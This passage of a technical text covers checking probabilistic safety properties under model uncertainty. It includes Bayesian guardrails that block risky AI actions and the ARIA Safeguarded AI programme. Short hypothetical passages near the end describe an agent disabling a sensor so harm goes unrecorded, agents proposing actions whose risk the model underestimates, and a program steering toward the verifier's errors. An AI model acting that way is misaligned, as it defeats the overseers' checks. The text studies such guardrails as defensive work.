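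### Verifying a set around a robust fit

A robust fit can still help verification if it comes with a bound on its error. Suppose a theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − τ over the data, that the fit is within total variation distance r₁ of the distribution behind the clean records. The analyst can then verify the property for every distribution within r₁ of the fit, and τ plays the role that δ did for confidence intervals. This requires explicit constants in the bound, which Cheng and colleagues' theorem does not give.

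Counting is enough to bound the effect of altered records on a single table row. Suppose an adversary altered at most 3 of the 15,000 pump records. In the worst case, the alarm was silent in 3 of the 300 recorded faults and the adversary changed those entries. The exact 95% upper limit on the alarm's failure rate then rises from 0.0099 to about 0.026. This new limit holds whatever the adversary knew, as long as no more than 3 records were altered.

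Each altered record can affect one row for every variable, so the analyst must make the full allowance for each variable. For the 100 pumps, with 10% of the records altered and sampling error ignored, each pump's rate could be from 0.35 to 0.55. The worst-case probability that 60 or more run at once is then 0.18, while the true value is 0.028. A filter with a proven error bound could give a much smaller set.

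If the system will serve a different population, at a distance of at most r₂ from the clean source, the triangle inequality gives

P(bad event) ≤ fitted probability + r₁ + r₂

Better fitting reduces only r₁. The prevalence of s3 differs by 0.08 between the hospital's two regions, so r₂ is at least that large. Even a perfect fit to clean records from the first region (r₁ = 0) gives a bound of 0.005 + 0.08 = 0.085 for the second region. The true probability there is 0.045.

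## How wrong the model can be before the property fails

The last bound depends on r₂, the distance between the old population and the new one, and a hospital opening a clinic rarely knows this distance. The analyst can instead compute the tolerance margin, the largest departure from the model at which the safety property still holds.

In the treatment example, the probability of an untreated severe case is half the prevalence of s3. The limit of 0.04 therefore holds up to a prevalence of 0.08, and the limit of 0.06 up to 0.12. This calculation does not require choosing a range of prevalences first, but a doctor still has to judge whether the prevalence at the new clinic could be above 0.08.

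An ambiguity ball has a margin too. If the estimated probability of the bad event is p and the limit is L, the worst case in a Kullback–Leibler ball reaches the limit at the radius

L × ln(L/p) + (1 − L) × ln((1 − L)/(1 − p))

For an estimate of 0.025, this margin is 0.0039 nats if the limit is 0.04 and 0.018 nats if the limit is 0.06. For the pump's smoothed estimate of 0.000033 and limit of 0.00005, it is less than four millionths of a nat. These margins cover every kind of change in the distribution, but they are as hard to judge as a radius, so a margin for a single parameter is often more useful.

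### Sensitivity functions

A sensitivity function gives the probability of interest as a function of one parameter x, with the rest of the network fixed. For an event, this function is a straight line because, as in credal networks, the probability of each complete outcome is a product with at most one entry from any row.

In a row with more than two values, the other entries usually change in proportion to their original values. If the entries are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first rises to 0.8, the others fall to 0.15 and 0.05. These other entries are still linear in x, so the event's probability is too.

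Calculations at two values of x are enough to draw the line. In *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, Chan and Darwiche (2011) also give a formula for the line's slope and show that finding the slopes for all parameters takes time of the same order as computing one probability.

A conditional probability divides one such line by another, so its sensitivity function has the form (ax + b)/(cx + d). Chan and Darwiche use a small network about a building, in which fire or tampering can set off an alarm and make people leave. Given smoke but no report of people leaving, the probability of fire is

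0.003165 / (0.9684x + 0.003165)

where x is the probability of smoke without a fire. At the current value of 0.01, the result is 0.25. It reaches 0.5 when x falls to about 0.0033. Someone who extended the slope at 0.01 in a straight line would conclude that x has to fall below zero, and that no error in x could make fire as likely as not. Margins for conditional probabilities therefore need the whole function.

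Chan and Darwiche's tool SamIam finds such thresholds automatically. In this example, the conclusion that fire is less likely than not holds for any prior probability of tampering below 0.80, but fails if the prior probability of fire rises from 0.01 to 0.03.

### A bound on every probability at once

Sensitivity functions require a calculation for each query. Chan and Darwiche also introduced a distance that limits the change in every query together. For two distributions P and Q over complete outcomes x,

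D(P, Q) = ln max Q(x)/P(x) − ln min Q(x)/P(x)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Moving from P to Q changes the odds of any event by at most a factor of exp(D) in either direction. Let M and m be the largest and smallest values of Q(x)/P(x). The move multiplies the event's probability by at most M and its complement's by at least m, so the odds grow by at most a factor of M/m = exp(D). The same argument applies if we consider only the outcomes that fit the evidence, so the bound also covers conditional probabilities.

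If only one yes/no row changes, D is the change in the logarithm of that row's odds. In the building network, raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 gives a D of about 0.6. Given no smoke and a report of people leaving, the probability of fire was 0.029 before this change. It must now be between 0.016 and 0.053, and full inference gives 0.021.

The distance also explains why tiny errors can matter. The pump's two flow sensors are each wrong in 1% of uses, so when they disagree, the main sensor is wrong with probability 0.5. If the backup's error rate is really 0.1%, this probability is 0.91. The backup's error rate changed by only 0.009, but its odds fell by a factor of about ten, and the odds that the main sensor is wrong rose by the same factor. A diagnosis with probability 0.9 is guaranteed to stay between 0.85 and 0.95 if a parameter at 0.5 stays between 0.39 and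 0.61. For a parameter at 0.01, the allowed range is only 0.006 to 0.016.

For the hospital, going from 0.025 to the limit of 0.04 multiplies the odds by 1.625, so the limit holds as long as D is at most ln 1.625, or 0.486. This allows the prevalence of s3 to rise from 0.05 to 0.079, just below the true margin of 0.08. It allows the symptom rate of s3 patients to vary only between 0.48 and 0.71, although the property holds at any symptom rate. The bound uses no information about the network, so it restricts a harmless parameter as tightly as the most harmful one.

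### Changing several parameters together

A margin for one parameter assumes that the others are exact. Suppose the estimates in the treatment example are a prevalence of 0.05, a positive-test rate of 0.5 for s3 patients and a symptom rate of 0.6. The hospital allows these to vary up to 0.075, between 0.4 and 0.6, and between 0.4 and 0.8:

| What varies | Worst-case probability of an untreated severe case |
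|---|---|
| Symptom rate only | 0.025 |
| Test rate only | 0.026 |
| Prevalence only | 0.0375 |
| All three | 0.042 |

Each change meets the limit of 0.04 on its own, but the combination breaks it. The symptom rate appears irrelevant when it alone changes because the test rate is then exactly 0.5, the only value at which the symptom rate's effect cancels.

Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, found the same effect in the building network. Given smoke and people leaving, the probability of tampering is 2.87%. Changing several parameters in the alarm's table together can lower it to 1%, but no change to a single parameter can, so the table looks irrelevant when parameters are checked one at a time. Finding joint changes within one table takes little more computation than finding single changes, but each further table multiplies the computation by roughly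 the table's size.

The Chan–Darwiche distance can bound the effect of joint changes with less computation, because the distance for a series of changes is at most the sum of their separate distances. If the odds of s3 rise by 20% and the odds in its test and symptom rows each move by 15%, the total distance is at most 0.46. The probability of an untreated severe case is then at most 0.039, which meets the limit, while the true worst case is 0.030.

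When several rows of the same table change, one of Chan and Darwiche's formulas can give too small a value because it counts only the row whose odds moved most. If one row moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and another from 0.01 to 0.02, the formula gives 0.70, but the definition gives ln(2/0.8), or 0.92. A certificate should use the definition, because the log-odds of some conditional probabilities can move by the full 0.92.

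Another way to find a joint margin is to widen all the ranges together from the same estimates until the worst case reaches the limit. If full size means a prevalence of up to 0.1, with the other two ranges as before, the limit of 0.04 holds up to about 53% of full size. That is a prevalence of up to 0.077, a test rate of 0.45 to 0.55 and a symptom rate of 0.49 to 0.71. If the solver gives only a sound bound, the margin may be too small but never too large. The result also depends on how fast each range grows relative to the others. The safe regions that Salmani and Katoen compute through Markov chains don't require choosing these relative rates, since they show every combination the tool could classify.

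### Total variation and the diameter

Leonelli, Smith and Wright (2024), in *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, argue for measuring errors by total variation instead. They object that the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Chan–Darwiche distance depend heavily on the exact values of small probabilities. In decision support, they argue, errors in these values usually have little effect on the result, and absolute differences are closer to the mistakes that experts and estimates make. The three measures do rank errors very differently:

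| Error | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler | Chan–Darwiche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected fault: true probability 10⁻⁴, model 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 11.5 |
| Coin: true probability of heads 0.5, model 0.523 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

Their argument is reasonable when the decision depends on common events. It is much weaker for the pump, whose safety property limits the probability of a rare event. Even a total variation of 0.0001 is twice the pump's limit.

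Their main tool is the diameter of a conditional table, which is the largest total variation distance between any two of its rows. The diameter is 0 if the variable does not depend on its parents, and 1 if at least two rows have no possible value in common. In asia, a standard example network about lung disease, the probability of shortness of breath is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 or 0.1, depending on which diseases the patient has, so the diameter is 0.8. For lung cancer given smoking, it is only 0.09.

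If the table for Y given X is exact but the distribution of X is wrong, then

error in Y ≤ diameter × error in X

where both errors are total variation distances. Correcting the distribution of X means moving some probability from one row to another, and no such move can change Y's distribution by more than the diameter times the probability moved.

This gives the hospital's margin exactly. The probability of being an untreated severe case is 0 for patients with s1 or s2 and 0.5 for those with s3, so the diameter is 0.5. The estimate of 0.025 is 0.015 below the limit, so the strain distribution can be off by as much as 0.015/0.5 = 0.03. The prevalence of s3 can therefore rise from 0.05 to 0.08 if the whole error is there.

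The diameters multiply along a chain of variables. In the asia network, smoking affects the chest X-ray only through lung cancer, and the diameters along this path are 0.09, 1 and 0.93. An error of 0.1 in the proportion of smokers therefore changes the probability of an abnormal X-ray by at most 0.0084. An analyst can estimate such a distant number roughly and focus on tables closer to the bad event.

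Leonelli and colleagues assign the same factor, 0.93 × 1 × 0.09, to errors anywhere in the group formed by smoking, bronchitis and lung cancer. This factor is too low for an error in the probability of lung cancer, which does not pass through the weak link from smoking. An error of 0.1 there changes the X-ray result by about 0.09. Decision functions also limit the method. The table of any rule that gives different outputs for different inputs has a diameter of 1, so the error does not shrink at that step.

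### When the graph is wrong

These parameter margins assume that the graph is correct. Suppose a pump has a main alarm and a backup, and tests show that each misses between 4% and 6% of faults (the figures are invented). The network has no arrow between the alarms, so the worst-case probability that both miss a fault is 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036. The safety property allows up to 0.005, so the pump passes the check.

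Both intervals are correct, because each alarm misses exactly 5% of faults. But the alarms share a battery, which is flat in 4% of faults, and then both fail. With a good battery, each misses about 1% of faults independently. The probability that both miss is therefore

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104² ≈ 0.040

which is eight times the limit. More data on each alarm would narrow the intervals around 5% and lower the computed bound to 0.0025, even further from the truth.

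The battery is a hidden common cause. An arrow from the main alarm to the backup can represent the battery's effect without including the battery in the model. The backup's table then has two rows, with a miss rate of about 80% when the main alarm also misses and 1% when it works. This model gives the right answer for the present pump but can mislead the manufacturer about changes. If the manufacturer fitted a perfect main alarm with its own battery, the model would predict a miss rate of 1% for the backup, but the actual rate would still be 5%.

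An omitted variable can also cause errors without linking two other variables. Suppose s3 causes symptoms in 90% of children and 40% of adults, and 40% of the hospital's s3 patients are children. The overall symptom rate among these patients is 0.6, which is within the range of 0.4 to 0.8. At a children's clinic the rate is 0.9, outside the range, although the disease is the same.

Merging a variable's values loses information in a similar way. Leonelli and colleagues tried this in a network learned from a survey of Italian companies. In that network, a company's main market influences whether it has public contracts. Treating regional and national markets as one value reduced the diameter of the contracts table from 0.344 to 0.111, so most of the dependence disappeared.

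A network can also omit an outcome, such as a fourth strain. An analyst can allow for this with an ε-contamination set, counting every patient with an unknown strain as an untreated severe case. With a worst case of 0.05 for the known strains, the limit of 0.06 then holds as long as unknown strains affect at most about 1% of patients.

### Remedies and their costs

If the graph may be wrong, the analyst can verify the property on several graphs and keep the highest bound. The result is sound if one of them is the true graph and its parameter sets contain the true values. Checking every possible graph soon becomes impossible, since four variables allow 543 graphs and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. The analyst can skip a graph if another candidate contains all its arrows and allows all its distributions. But if nobody has thought of the battery, every candidate graph may lack the arrow needed to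 account for it.

Adding the doubtful arrows to one graph and giving the affected rows wide sets of probabilities avoids having to list the possible graphs, but each extra yes/no parent doubles the number of rows in the table, and the bound can become very loose. If the backup's miss rate after a miss by the main alarm can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that both miss can be as high as 0.06, which is far above the limit. In the treatment network, adding an arrow from test to symptoms raises the worst case from 0.05 to 0.1 if the rows for s3 are completely unknown, and to 0.07 if they keep the original symptom range.

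A limit on the arrow's strength is a compromise. Leonelli and colleagues define this strength as the largest total variation distance between two rows that differ only in that parent's value. They suggest asking experts for the best and worst rows of a table before asking for all its entries. The hospital could ask how much higher the symptom rate of s3 patients could be after a negative test than after a positive one. If the difference is d, the probability of an untreated severe case is

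prevalence × 0.5 × (1 + d)

At a prevalence of 0.05, the limit of 0.04 holds as long as d is at most 0.6. The earlier example of a missing arrow, in which the rule left 86% of s3 patients untreated, had a difference of 0.72. At a prevalence of 0.1, the limit of 0.06 holds only if d is at most 0.2.

New data can reveal a missing arrow if they record the relevant variables together. *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson, 2021) describes software for validating a network before people rely on it. For the two alarms, it would be enough to count the faults that both miss. The expected count is about four in 100 faults. If the alarms were independent and their intervals correct, the chance of four or more would be about one in 2,000.

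A test that finds no double misses is weaker evidence, because after 100 faults the exact 95% upper limit on their rate is still 0.03, six times what the property allows. The manufacturer could instead test how often the backup misses faults that the main alarm has missed. Since the main alarm misses at most 6% of faults, the property holds if the backup misses no more than 8.3% of those. Showing this at 95% confidence takes at least 35 faults that the main alarm misses, or about 700 faults in all, and 35 is enough only if the backup catches every one. Even if the alarms were independent, that would happen only 17% of the time, so a realistic test has to be longer and allow a few misses.

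The hospital could continue the test after the system is in use by monitoring the prevalence of s3 at the new clinic, if a laboratory can identify the strain later, and withdrawing the certificate when the prevalence exceeds 0.08. If the true prevalence were 0.09, the hospital would need about 2,000 patients to have an even chance of detecting the excess at 95% confidence. By then the rule would have left about 90 severe cases untreated. Confidence sequences let the hospital check after every patient without invalidating the result, but they need even more data. The hospital could act sooner by withdrawing the certificate whenever the data no longer show that the prevalence is below 0.08, but this would cause more false alarms.

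The bad event is harder to count for the pump, because staff may never learn of a fault that neither alarm reported. Regular tests with deliberate faults can track the alarms' failure rates instead. These tests reveal that the alarms share a battery only if they test both alarms at the same time and under normal conditions of use.

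## Bounding harm when many world models remain plausible

Checking a property on several graphs and keeping the highest bound treats every candidate graph as equally credible. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead weigh the candidates by the evidence. Their candidates are whole theories of the world, which may differ in variables as well as parameters.

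A theory assigns a probability to everything an AI system might observe and to harm from any action in any situation. The analyst starts with a prior over a list of theories and updates it by Bayes' rule. Nobody can test a powerful AI system in every situation in advance, so a guardrail program checks each action just before the system takes it. It blocks the action if a sufficiently plausible theory gives too high a probability of harm.

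### Three theories about one action

Suppose an AI system that manages a hospital's pumps proposes a software update, and three theories remain (the figures are invented):

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update works | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The update has a minor bug | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| The update conflicts with the hardware | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0100 |

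Under the most probable theory, the probability of harm is 0.001, and the posterior average is about 0.012. If the hospital accepts a risk of up to 0.02, it would approve the update using either figure, even though the update has an even chance of causing harm if the conflict theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues look for the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. Taking the highest probability of harm over all theories would be safe, but then any theory, however far-fetched, could block any action. In this example, the conflict theory has the highest product, so the guardrail uses a risk of 0.5 and blocks the update.

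The risk estimate from this rule can change abruptly. If new evidence lowers the posterior of the conflict theory below about 0.0018, the theory that the update works has the highest product, and the estimate drops from 0.5 to 0.001.

### The result for independent data

The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true theory's distribution. The list of theories can be infinite but must be countable, the theories must all be different, and the true theory must have positive prior probability. Under these conditions, there is almost surely some number of observations N after which the rule never underestimates the true probability of harm.

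The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory's posterior p* exceeds every other. Let h* be its probability of harm, and let p and h be the posterior and probability of harm of the theory that the rule selects. The selected theory has the highest product, so p × h ≥ p* × h*. Since p* is at least p,

p* × h ≥ p × h ≥ p* × h*

and dividing by p* gives h ≥ h*.

The theorem does not give a value for N, so the hospital cannot tell whether it has enough data. Suppose the evidence rules out the conflict theory, which leaves posteriors of 0.92 for a working update and 0.08 for a minor bug. The products are 0.00092 and 0.0008, so the rule gives a risk of 0.001. If the bug is real, the true risk is ten times as high.

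The true theory gains probability faster when its predictions differ more from those of the other theories. With each observation, the logarithm of its odds against another theory grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. In the treatment example, this divergence was about 0.016 nats per patient for the network with the missing arrow. If a network with the arrow is true and the two start with equal priors, the average log-odds reach the equivalent of 1,000 to 1 after about 430 complete patient records.

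### The result for dependent data

A system that acts on the world influences its own observations, so they are rarely independent. In the second theorem, a theory is a distribution over whole sequences of observations, which may depend on each other in any way.

The rule ranks the theories by posterior probability, from highest to lowest. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never below the true risk of any action.

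To derive this, let w be the current posterior of the true theory. For a possible next observation z, let p(z) be its probability under the true theory, and m(z) its average probability over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is w × p(z)/m(z). The average of its reciprocal over the observations that the true theory can produce is

Σ p(z) × (1/w) × m(z)/p(z) = (1/w) × Σ m(z) ≤ 1/w

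because the probabilities m(z) sum to at most one. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior therefore never rises on average.

By Ville's inequality (1939), a nonnegative quantity that never rises on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share price. If the price had more than a δ chance of reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could make money on average by buying the share and selling it at that level, which is impossible if the price never rises on average.

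The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior starts at 1/prior. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ × prior, which is greater than α. The combined posterior in the rule is at most one, so the rule then keeps the true theory. The highest probability of harm among the kept theories is therefore at least the true probability of harm.

In the pump example, suppose each theory had a prior of 1/3. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0167, so the rule keeps all three theories and the bound is 0.5. For 90% confidence, α can be 0.03, so the rule drops the conflict theory, whose posterior is 0.02, and the bound falls to 0.01. The choice between 95% and 90% confidence therefore determines whether the guardrail blocks the update.

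The bound covers all actions at once, so the guarantee still holds if an agent searches for an action that passes. But a long list of theories makes the rule much more cautious. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00000005, and the rule has to keep theories with posteriors almost that small.

Both theorems fail if the true theory is not on the list, for example because every theory omits the battery that two alarms share. The posterior then favours the theories closest to the truth, as maximum likelihood does, and it may never settle. Suppose the only theories on the list are that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time, but the coin is fair. The posterior will swing forever between near-certainty in one theory and in the other.

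### An experiment with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options had ten random yes/no features that the agent could see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to the reward, and each reward also included random noise. The agent initially treated all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updated its beliefs after every reward.

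Harm meant a reward above a threshold, which made the bandit "explode" and ended the episode. This put the agent's goal in conflict with safety, since the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and it also ended if the guardrail blocked every option. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four ways of estimating the risk:

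| Estimate of the risk | Result |
|---|---|
| True theory, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no explosions at strict risk limits |
| Posterior average | No explosions at strict limits, frequent ones at looser limits |
| Highest product of posterior and harm | Very cautious, with few explosions and little reward |
| Highest harm among kept theories | Very cautious when α was near 0, frequent explosions when α was near 1 |

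With intermediate values of α, the last method performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that searching for a cautious theory beats averaging at the same level of reward.

Even when the guardrail used the true theory, the agent caused many explosions if the guardrail allowed a risk of 0.1 per action. An agent that takes 25 actions at that risk has a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. To keep the total risk below 5%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.002.

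The researchers also measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. However, for options with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous options, where an underestimate matters less. The theorem guarantees nothing here once α exceeds about 0.001, because the true list had a prior of only 1/1,024.

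The test was also favourable because the true theory was always on the list, and the list was short enough to compute every posterior exactly.

### Caution that data cannot remove

Some overcautious theories survive any amount of data. Suppose a theory agrees with the true theory on all data so far but predicts that the next software update will be fatal. Both theories give the past data the same probability, so their relative odds never change. If the fatal theory began with a tenth of the true theory's prior and the data rule out all others, its posterior settles at 1/11, or about 0.09. With 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05, so the rule keeps the fatal theory and blocks every update. As with a vacuous credal set, the analyst has to assume more at the start or find evidence on which the theories disagree. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to the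 agent.

Keeping such rivals can also be useful. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the hospital's sensors record it. While the sensors work, no data can distinguish the two. If an agent disabled a sensor, the records would begin to favour the theory about recordings, under which disabling sensors looks harmless. Until then, with a small enough α, the rule is very likely to keep both theories. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can therefore block the first attempt to disable a sensor.

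### Approximate posteriors

For realistic lists of theories, nobody can compute the posteriors exactly. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them or to draw theories in proportion to them. However, the sample may miss a rare but important theory. In the pump example, 100 draws from the exact posterior would miss the conflict theory 13% of the time. For a theory with a posterior of 0.001, it takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The error δ that the theorem allows does not cover these misses or any mistakes in the neural network.

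Finding the kept theories is harder than estimating a posterior, since it also involves ranking them. A weaker bound avoids the ranking:

true risk ≤ (highest product of posterior and harm) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

The weaker bound follows from the same lower limit on the true theory's posterior. With equal priors and 95% confidence, it gives 0.01/(0.05/3) = 0.6 for the pump update, close to the 0.5 from the stronger bound. If the true theory's prior were one in a thousand, it would give 200, which is useless as a bound on a probability.

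An agent under pressure to achieve its goal might also learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. This would be another case of the optimizer's curse, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The guardrail is one possible verifier for what Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. They require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, if possible by erring on the side of caution. They also rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

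| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

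They place Bayesian learning over theories at level 2, or higher if the result passes further checks. Level 5 corresponds to a vacuous credal set.

The framework calls for both probabilities and sets because some parts of the world are too complex to predict. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for each. In the pump example, the harm from a minor bug might depend on how nurses respond, so the minor-bug theory could give a range of 0.005 to 0.04 instead of 0.01. If the range doesn't affect the probability of the past data, the posteriors stay the same, and the bound at 90% confidence rises from 0.01 to 0.04.

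In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and others, each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its worst result over that set. A hypothesis can therefore describe some features of the world precisely and leave others open, which makes it more likely that at least one hypothesis is true.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a correction for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that meets the specification in the model does so in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000, so a system that runs for a long time needs a very accurate model.

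### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" checking the AI's outputs. Part of the budget was for training specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools.

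In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why he had cancelled that part. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He decided to broaden the mathematical toolkit instead, and named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration.

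Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, confirms that £18 million moved from machine learning to the toolkit. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme has therefore turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It runs until the end of 2027.

Imprecise probability remains part of the plan despite the change of direction. The thesis still calls for a modelling language that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and it lists moving from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one way to extend verification. One example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The thesis also proposes monitoring whether new observations fit the world model. The programme's web page,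 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists Kosoy's project on learning theory as closed and a project on probability led by the Oxford computer scientist Sam Staton as still active.

### Programs with unknown probabilities

One product of this research is IMP, a small programming language in which an engineer can write a model with credal sets as an ordinary program. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes its two kinds of coin flip. An ordinary flip has a known probability of heads, while a Knightian flip has an unknown probability that may be anything from 0 to 1. Combining the two gives a coin whose probability of heads lies in a chosen interval.

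In one example, a robot must advance two positions, and each attempt to move succeeds with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Trying both ends of the interval for each move gives four cases, and the probability of reaching the goal in two moves ranges from 0.36 to 0.81.

Every Knightian flip has a name. Flips with the same name share one unknown probability, while flips with different names can have different ones. For example, suppose a fair coin selects one of two branches, and each branch then makes a Knightian flip. Heads gives red in both branches, while tails gives green in one and blue in the other. Green scores 10, blue scores −10 and red scores 0. If the two flips share a name, green and blue are equally likely, so the expected score is 0. If they have different names, the expected score can be anything from −5 to 5.

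The language catches some mistakes before a program runs. It rejects a program that combines two parts that use the same name, because the engineer might have linked them by accident, and it does not compute a single exact probability for a program that contains a Knightian flip. But it cannot check whether two alarms share a failure rate, so an engineer who wrongly gives them one name could still obtain a false certificate.

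IMP translates each program into a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes/no branches. Existing languages for ordinary probabilistic programs already use such diagrams, and the only change is to leave the weights of the Knightian branches open. Liell-Cock and Staton offer three ways to find the range of a probability from the same diagram:

- **Exact enumeration** sets every unknown probability to 0 or 1 in all combinations. It gives the true bounds, but each additional name doubles the work.
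- **Gradient search** adjusts the unknown probabilities step by step to raise or lower the result. It is faster but, like ApproxLP, cannot certify a property.
- **Interval arithmetic** passes lower and upper values through the diagram once. Its bounds are sound but can be very loose.

In a test on an urn with up to 15 colours, enumeration had to try as many as 8,192 combinations. The running time of the other two methods grew much more slowly, but gradient search was accurate only up to nine colours.

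Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds partly because it ignores the fact that a coin's probabilities of heads and tails sum to one. If the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.8, it multiplies each end of that range by an unknown weight between 0 and 1 and adds the results, which gives an upper bound of 1.2. The circuit method of Wijk and colleagues keeps the sum constraint at every addition, so it gives 0.8. IMP is a prototype of about 1,200 lines for models with discrete variables. Its main contribution is to make the assumptions about shared unknowns explicit and partly checkable.

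### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

When Dalrymple and colleagues presented their framework on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter objected that predicting the world well is the hard part and that caution adds little. Suppose an AI system writes software, and a cautious verifier must use the world model to show that the code has no hidden security flaws. If the model cannot distinguish flawed code from safe code, the verifier will reject all of it. To approve anything useful, the verifier may need a model that can analyze code nearly as well as the AI system that wrote it. The commenter also doubted that anyone could prove much about a model so complex that even running it takes a lot of computation.

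The same commenter questioned the value of Bayesian methods. If the theories are neural networks, sampling them from a posterior may be little better than training several networks separately, since all of them can learn the same misleading pattern. The theorems of Bengio and colleagues do not resolve this objection, because they assume the true theory is among the candidates. Choosing the most cautious network does not avoid a mistake that every network makes.

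A defender of the framework replied that a world model only has to predict what matters for the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The critic answered that anything in the world might affect a safety-relevant variable, and that existing tools already handle the easy cases. The defender's example of a new case was using a detailed model of the human body to show whether a chemical is poisonous, but no such model exists yet.

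The most convincing reply in the discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues uses chess as an example. Learning the rules of chess is much easier than learning to play well. One could train a model of the rules, estimate how often it is wrong, and prove that a chess program cannot lose within a certain number of moves if the model is right. Human testers might miss a winning strategy against the program, but the proof would cover every strategy. If a real game contradicted the model, the operators could switch the program off.

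This shows that a verifier can be simpler than the system it checks, but an error rate measured on typical positions may not protect against a skilled player. If the model is wrong about one position in 10,000, a proof covering a million positions may include about a hundred errors, and the chess program may have learned to steer towards those positions. The defender acknowledged this risk.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system must be able to predict the world to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models must be possible by the time such systems become dangerous. But a system's ability to predict does not give people a model they can inspect. The argument is therefore weakest for questions such as how a whole society will react to an AI system, and strongest where the relevant rules are simple or designed by people. ARIA's firewall is one of the easier cases because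 a programming language has exact rules and the proof does not have to predict who will attack.
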